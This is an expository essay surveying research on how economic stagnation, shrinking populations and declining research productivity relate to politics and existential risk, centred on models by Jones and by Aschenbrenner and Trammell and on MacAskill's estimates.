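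To separate the effects of age and experience, Chinoy and colleagues used the World Values Survey, in which people of the same age had grown up in economies with very different growth rates. They compared 91,029 people's zero-sum thinking, scored from 0 to 1, with average yearly growth in income per person during their first 20 years of life. They adjusted for age, sex, year of birth, and differences between countries and survey rounds.

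The slope was −0.372, with a standard error of 0.099, so an extra percentage point of growth every year for 20 years was associated with a score only 0.004 lower. If growth fell from 2% to zero for a whole generation, the same slope would imply a rise of 0.007. For comparison, immigrants to the United States scored 0.044 lower than otherwise similar people on the American survey, though that survey used a different set of questions.

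The link is statistically clear but small. The World Values Survey has only one question on the subject, and answers to it correlate weakly with the fuller American measure (0.18), so the effect on people's general outlook could be larger or smaller. Faster growth may also have coincided with other changes, such as better schools or the end of a war.

Zero-sum thinking isn't the same as illiberalism. Americans who think this way tend to want tighter limits on immigration, but they also tend to support redistribution, universal health care and affirmative action. They lean towards the Democratic Party, although the most zero-sum Democrats were more likely than other Democrats to have voted for Donald Trump in 2016. Slower growth might therefore increase both hostility to immigrants and support for the welfare state.

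Americans whose families had moved up the income ladder over several generations were less prone to zero-sum thinking than others, but those whose families had moved down were not significantly more prone to it. This supports Friedman's emphasis on progress, because it suggests that a lack of advancement may matter even when nobody suffers a sudden loss.

### Slow growth in peace, fast growth in war

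Japan is the best-known case of a rich country that has grown slowly without violence. Since 1990 its output per person has risen by less than 1% a year on average, and pay has barely kept ahead of prices. It also had a banking crisis in the 1990s. Yet it has remained a peaceful democracy with very little violent crime.

Japan's party system did change. Funke and colleagues report that six new parties entered parliament in the four elections between 1990 and 2000. In 2009 the Democratic Party of Japan defeated the Liberal Democrats, who had governed almost continuously since 1955. Funke and colleagues also list Japan among the countries where far-right and right-wing populist parties more than doubled their vote after 2008. In July 2025, Sanseito, whose slogan is "Japanese First", won 14 seats in the upper house.

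That last result could be a delayed effect of slow growth, or it could be a reaction to falling living standards, since it followed several years in which prices rose faster than wages. Either way, Japanese voters expressed their discontent through ordinary elections. Low unemployment probably helped, as the rate peaked at only about 5.5%.

Italy is still a democracy at peace, but its politics fit Friedman's thesis better than Japan's do. Its income per person was hardly higher in 2019 than in 2000. The Five Star Movement, a new anti-establishment party, won a quarter of the vote in 2013, and a party with neo-fascist roots came first in 2022.

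Some fast-growing countries don't fit Friedman's argument well. He acknowledged China, Singapore and Saudi Arabia as exceptions, but predicted that continued growth would probably bring the Chinese more political freedom long before they became as rich as Westerners. Chinese income per person has more than tripled since he wrote, and the government has become more repressive. Ethiopia was one of the world's fastest-growing economies for some fifteen years before civil war broke out in its Tigray region in 2020. Germany industrialised quickly before 1914, and its growing power alarmed its rivals.

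A few exceptions don't disprove a claim about what usually happens. A broader trend also supported Friedman's claim, since the number of free countries rose from fewer than 50 in the 1970s to nearly 90 by the end of the century. But Freedom House, which produced those counts, has reported a decline in global freedom every year since the mid-2000s. The decline began during one of the best periods of growth poor countries have ever had.

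Stagnation can undermine dictatorships too. Friedman (2007), in *Capitalism, economic growth & democracy*, argues that the Soviet Union collapsed partly because its people, including most of the ruling elite, realised they were falling further behind the West. In 1990 the average Soviet standard of living was a third of the American one. Perhaps stagnation weakens whatever political system is in place, in which case it threatens democracy only where democracy already exists.

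### Slow growth or unequal growth?

Friedman defines growth as a rise in living standards for a clear majority of citizens, which the national growth rate doesn't measure. Suppose the richest tenth of a country's people receive 30% of its income. If the economy grows by 2% and they take the whole gain, their incomes rise by nearly 7% and everyone else's stay flat. If it grows by only 0.5% but every family's income rises at that rate, everyone is slightly better off, and only this second case counts as growth by Friedman's definition.

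His American example resembles the first. Output per person rose by more than a third between the early 1970s and the early 1990s, but most families gained little. Even in 2004, the average worker's weekly pay was 16% lower after inflation than three decades earlier. If economic conditions soured American politics in those years, the main problem was how the country shared its growth.

Redistribution can't replace growth forever, though. In the example above, taking all the income of the richest tenth would raise everyone else's by 43%. That equals 18 years of growth at 2%, and a government could do it only once. It would also provoke the kind of fight over shares of income that worries Friedman.

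Inequality may matter less for civil war. Miguel and colleagues note that the limited data show no systematic link between income inequality and conflict, although poor data could hide one. In poor countries, the evidence linking conflict to slumps is therefore stronger than the evidence linking it to inequality. In rich countries, it is hard to blame slow growth for political trends without first checking whose incomes stopped rising.

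### From hostile politics to existential risk

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord uses the term *existential risk factor* for anything that raises the chance of an existential catastrophe, whether or not it could cause one directly. He suggests looking for "stressors for humanity or for our ability to make good decisions", and his first example is global economic stagnation. He says more tentatively that prosperity may help protect humanity.

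Stagnation could plausibly lead to catastrophe, but this is more an assumption than a finding. Estimating the risk requires knowing how much stagnation raises the chance of, say, a great-power war, and how much such a war raises the chance of extinction or permanent collapse. Suppose a century of stagnation increased the chance of a great-power war from 20% to 30%, and such a war added five percentage points to the chance of an existential catastrophe. By making war more likely, stagnation would then add half a percentage point to the chance of an existential catastrophe.

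Those numbers are invented, and the studies of politics are of little help in replacing them. Miguel and colleagues deliberately left out wars between countries, and both their work and the voting studies concern events that humanity has survived many times.

Banking crises provide some evidence about Ord's other concern, the ability to make good decisions. Funke and colleagues found that since the Second World War, governing parties' share of the vote has fallen by about four percentage points after these crises, and parliaments have gained one extra party on average. Weaker governments were also more likely to fall. This could make it harder to prepare for a pandemic or negotiate an arms treaty. But most of these effects faded within ten years, and they followed financial crashes rather than decades of slow growth.

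Ord is also concerned with stagnation everywhere at once, which no modern society has experienced. When one country stagnates, its people can see others getting ahead, as Soviet citizens did. If every country stagnated, dictatorships would face less of this pressure and might last longer, which matters because Ord counts a permanent global tyranny as an existential catastrophe. But no country could unsettle the balance of power by growing faster than its rivals.

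The effect may also depend on how fast the world is already growing. Moving from no growth to modest growth could calm politics, while speeding up already rapid growth might mainly hasten the invention of weapons. Ord accepts that some variables raise existential risk over part of their range and lower it over another, but he doesn't discuss growth as one of them. Even proof that stagnation makes politics more hostile would not be enough to classify stagnation as a risk factor, because it would also delay new weapons and defences against them.

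## Shrinking populations and the supply of new ideas

People in most rich countries already have too few children to replace themselves, and producing new technology takes more and more researchers. If both trends continue, growth could fade out worldwide without any government choosing to slow it.

### More researchers for the same growth

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, split growth into two parts:

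growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

If research productivity were constant, twice as many researchers would produce twice the growth rate. Bloom and colleagues tested this on computer chips. Since the early 1970s, the number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years, which is steady growth of 35% a year. They added up the research spending of about 40 chip companies and equipment makers, then divided it by graduate wages to estimate how many researchers the money could hire. Between 1971 and 2014 that number rose 18-fold. Transistor counts grew no faster, so research productivity must have fallen by a factor of 18, or 6.8% a year.

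Every version of the estimate shows a large fall, but the exact factor depends on whose research it counts. It is 8 if each company's spending counts only in proportion to its share of semiconductor patents, and about 350 if only Intel's research counts.

Research productivity has fallen in other fields besides chips. American yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, but the research effort to raise them grew between 3-fold and more than 20-fold, depending on the crop and the measure. Research on cancer and heart disease also became less productive. For the whole American economy, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s while productivity growth has slowed somewhat, so research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41.

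"Research productivity" here means percentage growth per researcher, so a decline doesn't mean that today's researchers are worse at their jobs. A doubling of chip density in 2014 added about three million times as many transistors as a doubling in 1971. Bloom and colleagues concede that a more accurate title would ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. But steady growth in living standards is exponential too, so the finding still matters for incomes.

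### When the number of researchers falls

Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth*, worked out what happens if ideas keep getting harder to find and the population also shrinks. His central equation is

g = a·L^λ·A^(−β)

Here A is the stock of ideas, g is its growth rate, L is the number of researchers and a is a constant. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If λ = 1 and β = 3, maintaining the same growth rate takes eight times as many researchers each time A doubles. Jones simplifies by assuming that everyone contributes ideas, so L is the whole population.

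If L grows at a steady rate n, g settles at λn/β. If L is constant, growth keeps slowing but ideas accumulate without limit. If L shrinks at a rate η, however, A levels off at

(1 + β·g₀/(λη))^(1/β)

times today's level, where g₀ is today's growth rate. There is a ceiling because a shrinking population can do only a limited amount of research. With λ = 1, a population that falls by 1% a year forever will do only as much research in total as today's population could do in a century.

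If β is 3, λ is 1, and both g₀ and η are 1%, the formula gives (1 + 3)^(1/3), or 1.59, so ideas end up only 59% above today's level. Income per person does too in the simplest version of the model. Bloom and colleagues' data also fit λ = ¾ and β = 2, which would put the ceiling 91% above today's level. If ideas were not getting harder to find, the ceiling would be 172% above today's level. Jones calls this outcome the Empty Planet because living standards stop rising while the population shrinks towards zero.

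The table applies his equation to different rates of population change, with β = 3, λ = 1 and ideas initially growing at 1% a year. Today's stock of ideas is set to 1.

| Yearly change in researchers | After 100 years | After 200 years | After 500 years | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1% | 1.83 | 2.72 | 7.62 | None |
| 0 | 1.59 | 1.91 | 2.52 | None |
| −0.5% | 1.50 | 1.69 | 1.87 | 1.91 |
| −1% | 1.43 | 1.53 | 1.58 | 1.59 |

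The harm from population decline builds slowly. After a century, a world that loses 1% of its researchers a year has only 10% fewer ideas than one with a constant number of researchers. Most of the early slowdown comes from ideas getting harder to find, which would happen even without population decline.

When Jones lets people in his model choose how many children to have, they have fewer than would be best for society because they don't take into account that their children's ideas will benefit everyone. A government could correct this with subsidies for children. But the more knowledge there is per person, the less an extra person's ideas add, so if the government waits until productivity growth has fallen below about 0.1% a year, even the best policy from then on leads to the Empty Planet.

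That deadline is distant, since growth would take about 170 years to fall from 1% to 0.1% with the values in the table and a population shrinking by 0.5% a year. The trap also depends on how much the government values additional people for their own sake, which is an ethical question.

Some historical evidence suggests that larger populations develop more technology. The economist Michael Kremer compared regions that rising seas separated at the end of the last ice age. By 1500 the most populous, Eurasia and Africa, had the most advanced technology, followed in order by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. Tasmanians even lost some of the techniques they had started with, and the few people on nearby Flinders Island died out. But the regions differed in climate, crops and animals as well as population, and a small isolated island is a poor guide to a world with libraries and the internet.

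### How fast populations may shrink

A population needs about 2.1 births per woman to replace itself. In its 2024 projections, the United Nations put the world average at about 2.25, less than half the level of the 1960s, and more than half of all countries were below replacement. The rate in 2024 was about 1.6 in the United States, about 1.0 in China and 0.75 in South Korea.

The world's population will nevertheless keep growing for decades, because so many people are young. The UN expected it to rise from 8.2 billion in 2024 to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then decline slowly. Researchers at the University of Washington expect fertility to fall faster, to about 1.8 children per woman in 2050 and 1.6 in 2100. A lasting rate of 1.6 would make each generation about a quarter smaller than the last. With 30 years between generations, the population would shrink by roughly 0.9% a year,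 close to the 1% in the example.

The number of researchers could hold up for a while even as the population shrinks, because many talented people in India, China and elsewhere have never had the chance to do research, and women still face barriers in many fields. But this supply of untapped talent is finite, and rich countries have already used much of theirs. In *My Favorite Chad Jones Papers* (For Our Posterity), Aschenbrenner highlights a calculation that about 1.7 percentage points of America's 2% yearly growth since the 1950s came from temporary sources. These include longer schooling and a rising share of workers in research, neither of which can increase forever.

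### MacAskill's long plateau

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill uses this economic problem to argue that stagnation prolongs humanity's exposure to danger. He fears that humanity could get stuck at a level of technology where it can engineer pandemics but not protect itself from them.

In the *End Notes* to What We Owe The Future, MacAskill puts a 35% chance on growth slowing towards stagnation this century, 30% on growth speeding up, 25% on growth continuing at about the same rate, and 10% on a catastrophe that kills billions. He warns that he will probably soon disagree with several of these numbers.

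The 35% is the probability that total world output grows "somewhat slower, tending towards stagnation", which is broader than growth at or near zero. A shrinking population also slows growth in total output, even if income per person keeps rising. The chance that living standards stop improving should therefore be lower than 35%.

MacAskill points out that even if stagnation is 90% likely to last only a couple of centuries, a 10% chance that it lasts ten thousand years makes its expected length more than a thousand years. He puts the risk of civilisation ending this century, excluding an AI takeover, at 0.1 to 1%. If that risk stayed the same in every later century, the chance of civilisation ending during stagnation would be 1 to 8%, weighting the two possible lengths by their probabilities. He thinks stagnation is 35% likely to happen, which brings the overall risk to 0.4 to 3%. He puts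 the risk of a takeover by misaligned AI this century at about 3%. On these figures, rushing AI development to avoid stagnation would be hard to justify if it made a takeover much more likely. The case for avoiding stagnation would be stronger if weapons during that period were deadlier than today's.

In *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, the philosopher Schliesser (2022) objects that MacAskill treats a scenario from a model as a prediction. Jones writes that his own results are "not a forecast". Small errors in a growth model become enormous over centuries. Schliesser also thinks MacAskill neglects the institutions that help or hinder research.

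Schliesser's most practical objection is about education. MacAskill compares a shrinking world to one in which only Switzerland produces new technology, and Schliesser asks what would happen if much of the world were as well educated as the Swiss. In Jones's model, better education would raise the ceiling on ideas considerably but not remove it. If it immediately made the research workforce five times as productive, ideas in the example above would level off at 2.5 times today's level instead of 1.6. There would also be a long time to improve education, because a population of ten billion shrinking by 1% a year would take about 700 years to fall to the size of Switzerland's.

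Other critics put the chance of stagnation closer to 5%, mainly because they expected AI to be able to do research this century. MacAskill has since moved towards their view of AI. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said he had "really changed" his view of how soon such AI might arrive, and took seriously the possibility of human-level AI within three to five years. Since he assumed in his notes that a world with human-level AI would not stagnate, his 35% estimate now looks too high by his own reasoning.

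### Frey on why progress stops

Progress can also stop while the population is still growing. The Oxford economist Carl Benedikt Frey argues in his book *How Progress Ends* that a country needs different institutions to invent a technology than to exploit it. Nobody can tell in advance which inventions will work, so invention thrives where many independent investors can each take a chance. Once a technology is known to work, large organisations are good at producing it cheaply and in quantity, but they also gain a reason to block any technology that might replace it.

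Frey's clearest example is the Soviet Union, which grew quickly for about four decades by copying and expanding heavy industry. In Capitalisn't's *Why Human Progress Is Not Inevitable*, he describes a Soviet aircraft engineer who could ask the Red Army for money, and then perhaps two or three other bodies. If they all refused, the idea went undeveloped. In the United States, the venture capital firm Bessemer turned Google down in 1999, but Google could go to other investors. The Soviet Union had no good way to choose among untested technologies, and it contributed almost nothing to the computer revolution.

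Frey sees milder versions of the same problem today. China's growth relied on provincial governors who could experiment, but Beijing has taken back much of their power. In the United States, established companies lobby for protection, buy promising rivals to close them, and use large collections of patents to keep out newcomers. Frey told Pethokoukis, in *Why progress stops*, that computers and the internet brought only about a decade of faster productivity growth.

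This suggests a different explanation for Bloom and colleagues' results. If research productivity has fallen because powerful companies and officials block new ideas, better institutions could raise it again. That explanation may hold for some industries, but it doesn't fit computer chips well. Chip companies competed hard and kept doubling chip density on schedule, yet they needed 18 times as many researchers to do it.

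In Frey's account, societies have usually escaped such blockages through foreign competition or public pressure. Prussia began to abolish its guilds after Napoleon defeated it in 1806, and American reformers won a professional civil service and antitrust laws in the late nineteenth century. Foreign competition is an uncomfortable remedy for anyone worried about survival, because the rivalry that forces governments to reform can also lead to war.

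### Automated researchers

The researchers in Jones's equation need not be human. If AI can do research, the number of effective researchers can grow while the population shrinks. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, treats research as a set of tasks that machines gradually take over, leaving people to concentrate on the tasks that remain.

How much this helps depends on whether a lot of one task can make up for too little of another. Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ. When σ is below 1, the scarcest task holds back the rest, as when a laboratory can design a thousand drugs a day but test only ten. If people must still do a share m of the tasks, and machines for the others are plentiful, automation multiplies the number of effective researchers by

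(1/m)^(1/(1−σ))

If σ is ½, automating half of all research tasks has the same effect as quadrupling the number of researchers, and automating 90% has the same effect as multiplying it by 100. But if automation stops there, ideas still level off as the population shrinks. In the example with a 1% yearly decline, they would level off at 2.4 times today's level with half of tasks automated and at 6.7 times with 90% automated.

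To escape the ceiling, automation has to continue. If machines take over a fraction θ of the remaining human tasks every year, and λ is 1, the long-run growth rate of ideas is

g = (θ/(1−σ) − η)/β

With σ = ½, β = 3 and a population shrinking by 1% a year, growth continues as long as θ, the share of remaining tasks automated each year, is above 0.5%. Automating 2% a year would sustain growth of 1%, and automating 10% would raise it to about 6%. So it takes much less automation to avoid stagnation than to transform the economy.

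Automation alone does not guarantee faster growth. Machines have been replacing human labour for 150 years, through electricity, engines and computers, while American income per person has kept growing at about 2% a year. Jones suggests that growth might have slowed without those inventions, and that AI could be the next one to keep it at 2%. Growth would speed up only if AI automated tasks faster than earlier technologies did.

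If AI took over every research task, machines would replace L in the equation altogether:

g = a·K·A^(−β)

Here K is the stock of machines. Jones notes that growth could then explode, for example if β is below 1. But Bloom and colleagues' figures for the whole economy imply a β of about 3. If people still had to make the goods, including the machines, growth at that value would jump and then fade as ideas became harder to find. If machines could also make all the goods, including more machines, each new idea would make the machines multiply faster, and growth would keep accelerating even with a β of 3. The notes to What We Owe The Future similarly conclude that growth would accelerate if AI could substitute for human workers and the AI workforce could grow faster than the human population.

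The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether some essential task will stay slow. Jones takes the history of computers as a warning that one could. Computers have become far more powerful and are used everywhere, but spending on information technology has stayed at roughly 2 to 3% of American output since the 1980s because prices fell so quickly. This is what one would expect if σ is below 1. Some research tasks may also be slow for physical reasons, since a clinical trial has to wait for patients to recover or fall ill.

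Software gives more support to those who expect rapid change. In October 2025 Jones put the productivity gain from AI in software at 25% and asked whether AI agents might automate most coding within a decade. By late 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading AI companies. This suggests a high θ in one kind of work, and better code can speed up AI research itself, but it doesn't show that other research will follow at the same pace. Frey expects AI to raise growth, but doubts the increase will be huge.

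Even if AI is the best escape from stagnation, a shrinking population gives little reason to hurry. In the example with a 1% yearly decline, ideas would still be growing at 0.7% a year after a ten-year delay, and most of the slowdown would have happened even if the population had stayed constant. The UN projects that the world's population won't start to fall for about sixty years. MacAskill himself wrote in 2022 that he didn't know whether speeding up AI would be good or bad.

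A permanent pause would be different. Frey worries that established companies would take control of any barriers meant to slow technology and keep them in place for a long time. If that happened to limits on automated research, a policy meant to provide a few years of safety could block the main way to escape the Empty Planet outcome.

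## The Aschenbrenner-Trammell model: faster growth, lower extinction risk

When MacAskill estimates the danger of stagnation, he assumes the risk stays the same in every century. Leopold Aschenbrenner and the economist Philip Trammell instead model how the risk would change as technology advances and people get richer. They conclude that faster progress usually improves humanity's chance of long-run survival, even if some of the new technology is dangerous.

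Aschenbrenner wrote the first draft as a summer fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, under Trammell's supervision, and presented it in a 2019 forum post, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*. A working paper followed in 2020, a much simpler joint version in 2024, and another revision in December 2025. The argument has become more general and its conclusion more qualified.

### Why speed can lower risk

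Let A be the level of technology and δ(A) the hazard rate at that level. In a short time dt the chance of catastrophe is δ dt, so the chance of having survived shrinks by that proportion. The chance of surviving until year T is therefore

S(T) = exp(−∫₀ᵀ δ(A(t)) dt)

As T goes to infinity, the integral becomes the cumulative risk, R. Trammell and Aschenbrenner then add up the same risk by level of technology instead of by year. If technology advances by Ȧ a year, the world spends dA/Ȧ years crossing a small stretch dA, so

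R = ∫ (δ(A)/Ȧ) dA

where the integral runs from today's technology upwards. Because Ȧ is in the denominator, doubling the speed across any stretch halves the risk from that stretch, however dangerous it is.

Suppose the world is 100 steps of progress away from complete safety, and each year before then carries a 0.1% risk of catastrophe. At one step a year, humanity has a 90.5% chance of reaching safety. At two steps a year, getting there takes 50 years and the chance rises to 95.1%. If progress stops permanently halfway, the yearly risk never ends and catastrophe eventually becomes almost certain.

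The result is very different if each step carries the 0.1% risk, as it might if the danger came from trying out each new technology. Humanity then takes the same 100 risks at any speed, and stopping halfway avoids 50 of them.

| Chance of long-run survival | 0.1% risk per year | 0.1% risk per step |
|---|---|---|
| One step a year | 90.5% | 90.5% |
| Two steps a year | 95.1% | 90.5% |
| Ten-year pause halfway, then one step a year | 89.6% | 90.5% |
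| Permanent stop halfway | 0% | 95.1% |

With state risk, a speed-up can look like a mistake to the people living through it, because if the next few technologies are dangerous, faster progress brings them sooner and raises the hazard rate, perhaps for decades. Without the speed-up, the same dangers would still have come, and they would have lasted longer. The formula for pure state risk works for a peak in risk of any height, so the argument holds even if the coming peak is very high. A commenter on *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* suggested that the argument fails if the peak is high enough. That would be right if speed itself added danger, or if people cared more about the next century than about survival forever.

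Returning to an earlier level of technology doesn't help either. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to 1924. The yearly risk may have been much lower then, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again, and if this happened enough times, one of the standoffs would presumably end in catastrophe.

If the hazard rate never falls far enough towards zero, R is infinite and catastrophe is certain with or without a temporary acceleration. In this simple model, a temporary acceleration therefore either improves the chance of surviving forever or leaves it at zero. But that chance doesn't measure how long humanity lasts before a catastrophe. A world that stays at a hazard rate of 0.1% a year can expect to last 1,000 years, while one that advances to a permanent rate of 0.5% can expect only 200. Anyone who values the lives lived in the meantime would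 prefer the first, even though neither world has any chance of lasting forever. In slides from January 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that concern for the short term can justify slowing technology.

### Why richer societies might buy safety

The formula gives no reason to expect that advanced technology will be safe. If technology has made the world more dangerous so far, speeding it up in the hope that the trend will reverse is a gamble. Aschenbrenner and Trammell answer that people will pay more for safety as they get richer.

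In Aschenbrenner's 2019 draft, society divides its workers and scientists between consumption goods, C, and safety goods, H. The hazard rate is

δ = δ̄·C^ε·H^(−β)

where δ̄ is a constant. If ε is smaller than β, growth in both sectors makes the world safer even when safety's share of the workforce stays fixed. If ε is larger, a fixed share leads to catastrophe, and society has to keep moving people into safety. If ε is much larger, nothing works. Aschenbrenner thought that ε was probably larger than β, because the danger seems to have grown over the past century even though safety efforts have probably taken a rising share of output. He also found the hopeless case "surprisingly possible".

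For the 2024 version, as Growiec and Prettner point out, he and Trammell replaced safety goods with a single policy choice, x:

C = A·x

δ = δ̄·A^α·x^β

Here A is the most that people could consume with current technology, and x is the share they actually consume. They give up the rest for safety, by banning risky production methods or by paying for things like pandemic detection. If α is 1 and β is 2, doubling A doubles the hazard rate, and halving x cuts it to a quarter.

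Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that β is larger than α. A society can then reduce risk by keeping consumption constant and spending all the gains from technology on safety. With the values above, each doubling of technology would halve the hazard rate. If β were no larger than α, only a collapse in consumption could prevent catastrophe.

A planner chooses x to give people the best lives they can expect, counting future welfare for less than present welfare. The parameter γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. At γ = 1, a 1% rise in consumption is worth the same to everyone, while at higher values it is worth less to the rich. Once the planner begins to sacrifice consumption, the best policy satisfies

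C^(1−γ) = β·δ·v

where v is the value of humanity's future. The left side is the benefit of a small percentage rise in consumption, and the right side is the harm from the extra risk. If γ is above 1, the left side shrinks as people get richer while v approaches a ceiling, so the planner has to lower δ to keep the two sides equal. At γ = 1.5, each doubling of consumption eventually cuts the hazard rate by 29%.

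In a poor society, extra consumption is worth more than the safety gained by giving it up, so the planner sets x at 1 and the hazard rate rises with technology. Later the planner begins to give up consumption for safety, and the hazard rate falls. This rise and fall is called the *existential risk Kuznets curve*, after the environmental Kuznets curve, on which pollution rises and then falls as a country develops.

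The curve appears even if the planner discounts the future heavily, provided that γ is above 1. At exactly 1, the hazard rate falls too slowly to allow permanent survival, and below 1 it levels off above zero. Most economic estimates put γ above 1, but they come from studies of topics such as labour supply and asset prices, which may be a poor guide to how people would trade consumption against extinction risk.

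In this model, growth therefore also leads people to pay for strict safety policies sooner, and the expectation of a richer future gives the planner more reason to protect it now.

### What the simulations imply

Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate the model with 2% growth, a 2% discount rate and the values of α, β and γ used above. Their simulation starts in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. They chose the constants so that the hazard rate today is about 0.1% a year, a common assumption that goes back to the *Stern Review* on climate change. In the simulation, the hazard rate rises for roughly another 25 years, to a little under 0.18%, and then declines, giving humanity about a 65% chance of long-run survival from today.

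Aschenbrenner and Trammell then imagine that technology advances by ten years overnight, which would make potential consumption 22% higher. This would raise the chance of survival by only 0.7 percentage points. Halving the hazard rate for the next 20 years by some other means would raise it slightly more.

In the long run the hazard rate falls by only 0.4% a year, so a tenfold reduction takes nearly six centuries. Potential consumption keeps growing at 2% a year, but actual consumption grows at only 0.8%. Two centuries after the turning point, people would be giving up more than nine-tenths of their potential consumption for safety. They would still consume over four times as much as at the turning point, so such a policy isn't absurd, but no government has ever come close to it.

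In the 2019 simulation, which also starts from a present hazard rate of about 0.1%, humanity has only a 19.3% chance of survival, mainly because the risk keeps rising for centuries before it falls. When Aschenbrenner raised population growth from 1% to 2% for 30 years, which speeds up research in his model, the chance rose to 20.8%. Faster growth improves the chance of survival in both versions, but the percentages themselves mean little, given the gap between 19.3% and 65%.

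In 2019 Aschenbrenner also simulated a boom followed by a slowdown that returned the economy to its old path. The temporary boom lowered the chance of survival by 0.17 points, because it added consumption during a dangerous period without making people permanently richer. A slump with a full recovery raised the chance of survival. The model therefore supports faster growth only when the gains are permanent, and it gives no reason to fear a pause if the economy fully catches up afterwards.

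Technology can keep growing and still grow too slowly for humanity to survive. With the 2024 values, survival is possible only if technology eventually grows faster than the fifth power of time. In Jones's model of ideas, technology grows with about the cube root of time if the number of researchers is constant, and it approaches a ceiling if that number shrinks. If both models are right, humanity can't survive indefinitely without growing numbers of human or automated researchers. Trammell and Aschenbrenner avoid this problem by assuming that technology can grow at 2% a year forever.

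### Speeding up only part of technology

The results so far assume that everything affecting risk speeds up together or that policy responds optimally. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show with a simple counterexample what can happen otherwise. Suppose that

δ = δ̄·A·x, with x = (1 + t)^(−2)

Here x stands for policies and protective tools that improve at a rate independent of technology. If A grows like (1 + t)^k, the hazard rate is proportional to (1 + t)^(k−2). Cumulative risk is finite when k is below 1 and infinite when k is above 1, so speeding up A can reduce the chance of survival to zero.

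Suppose the hazard rate starts at 1% a year. With k = ½, humanity has a 98% chance of surviving indefinitely. With k = 1½, it has an 83% chance of surviving a century, a 14% chance of surviving 10,000 years and no chance of surviving indefinitely. Safety improves just as fast in both cases, but in the second it doesn't keep up with the danger.

This could easily happen in practice, because treaties take years to negotiate and regulators need time to understand a new technology even if engineers work twice as fast. In an earlier summary of the 2024 paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner wrote that acceleration "typically decreases" the risk that a catastrophe ever occurs. In the revised summary, they limited this claim to "sector-neutral" acceleration, which speeds up all technology equally. They also note that promoting vaccines while discouraging the technology for engineering pathogens, an approach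 known as differential technological development, may do more good than changing the speed of all research.

### When the steps themselves are dangerous

To represent transition risk, Trammell and Aschenbrenner multiply the hazard rate by Ȧ^ζ, so that it depends on the speed of progress. Without any policy response, cumulative risk becomes

R = ∫ δ̄·A^α·Ȧ^(ζ−1) dA

If ζ is 1, speed doesn't affect cumulative risk, as in the example with a 0.1% risk per step. Jones's model of AI risk also works this way. If ζ is below 1, faster progress still lowers cumulative risk. If ζ is above 1, the hazard rate is convex in speed, so doubling the speed more than doubles the yearly risk. Running two dangerous experiments at once is then riskier than running them one after the other, perhaps because supervisors can't watch both properly.

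State risk and convex transition risk pull in opposite directions. Suppose that at s steps a year the hazard rate is a + b·s², where a is the state risk. The 100 steps take 100/s years, so

R = 100·(a/s + b·s)

which is lowest at s = √(a/b). The table uses 0.1% for a and 0.025% for b.

| Steps a year | State risk over the journey | Transition risk over the journey | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
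| ½ | 0.2 | 0.0125 | 80.9% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.025 | 88.2% |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 90.5% |
| 4 | 0.025 | 0.1 | 88.2% |
| 8 | 0.0125 | 0.2 | 80.9% |

The safest speed here is two steps a year. In the December 2025 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner centre their argument on this trade-off and criticise earlier studies for assuming that stagnation is perfectly safe. They conclude that the growth rate with the lowest cumulative risk is typically positive and "may easily be high". Below that rate, faster growth makes people richer and safer. According to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business commentary, the safest rate can be finite but stays positive "as long as there is any state risk at all".

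2PM concludes from the paper that slowing technology usually makes civilisation less safe. But the safest rate of progress can be positive and still be slow. If b in the example were 0.4% instead of 0.025%, the safest speed would fall from two steps a year to half a step, and a world advancing at one step a year would be safer if it slowed down.

A good policy response can make faster technological progress safer. When there is more danger at one time, the planner has more reason to spend on safety, and some measures, such as testing wastewater for new diseases, protect against many experiments at once. With β = 2 and γ = 1.5, Trammell and Aschenbrenner's condition for a brief acceleration to lower risk loosens from ζ below 1 to ζ below 5. But this applies only after society has begun to sacrifice consumption for safety, which is still about 25 years away in their simulation. They also admit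 that the model overstates the savings from shared safety measures, since every laboratory needs its own safety equipment.

Any estimate of how much of today's risk would remain if progress stopped is a matter of judgment. In a later exchange below Aschenbrenner's 2019 post, one commenter cited Ord's estimate of a 19% risk of man-made existential catastrophe over the next century, and thought the risk might be between 0.3% and 4% without new technology. Someone pointed out in reply that most of Ord's 19% comes from technologies that don't exist yet. If the current hazard rate is 1% a century and comes mostly from existing dangers such as nuclear weapons, stopping progress might lower it only to 0.8%.

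Even so, a stagnant world with a 0.8% risk per century would take about 2,600 years to reach a cumulative risk of 19%. A permanent stop could therefore be safer for a very long time, even though it would make eventual catastrophe almost certain.

### Rival governments and uncertain formulas

The planner in the model chooses for the whole world. Carl Shulman, a researcher on existential risk, objected that this leaves out most of the problem. If humanity made such choices together, it would spend nothing on nuclear weapons for use in war. Governments build them because they fear one another, and Shulman argued in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* that this fear can drive spending on dangerous technology however rich people are. If states could resolve their conflicts and understood the risks, they could already have both high consumption and very low existential risk.

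One reply is that governments neglect existential risk more from impatience than from rivalry. If the United States cared about foreigners as much as its own citizens, it might pay ten times as much to reduce the risk, but if it cared about all future generations as much as the present one, it might pay thousands of times as much or more. Shulman answered that concern for the distant future can also make rivalry worse. When only the United States had nuclear weapons, some scientists favoured a preventive war because they feared permanent totalitarian rule.

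Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that policy is imperfect, and they cite later work by Shulman and Elliott Thornley arguing that governments spend far too little on preventing catastrophes, even by ordinary economic standards. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that slowing technology would lower cumulative state risk only if the policy failure were severe and lasting enough to outweigh the benefits of growth.

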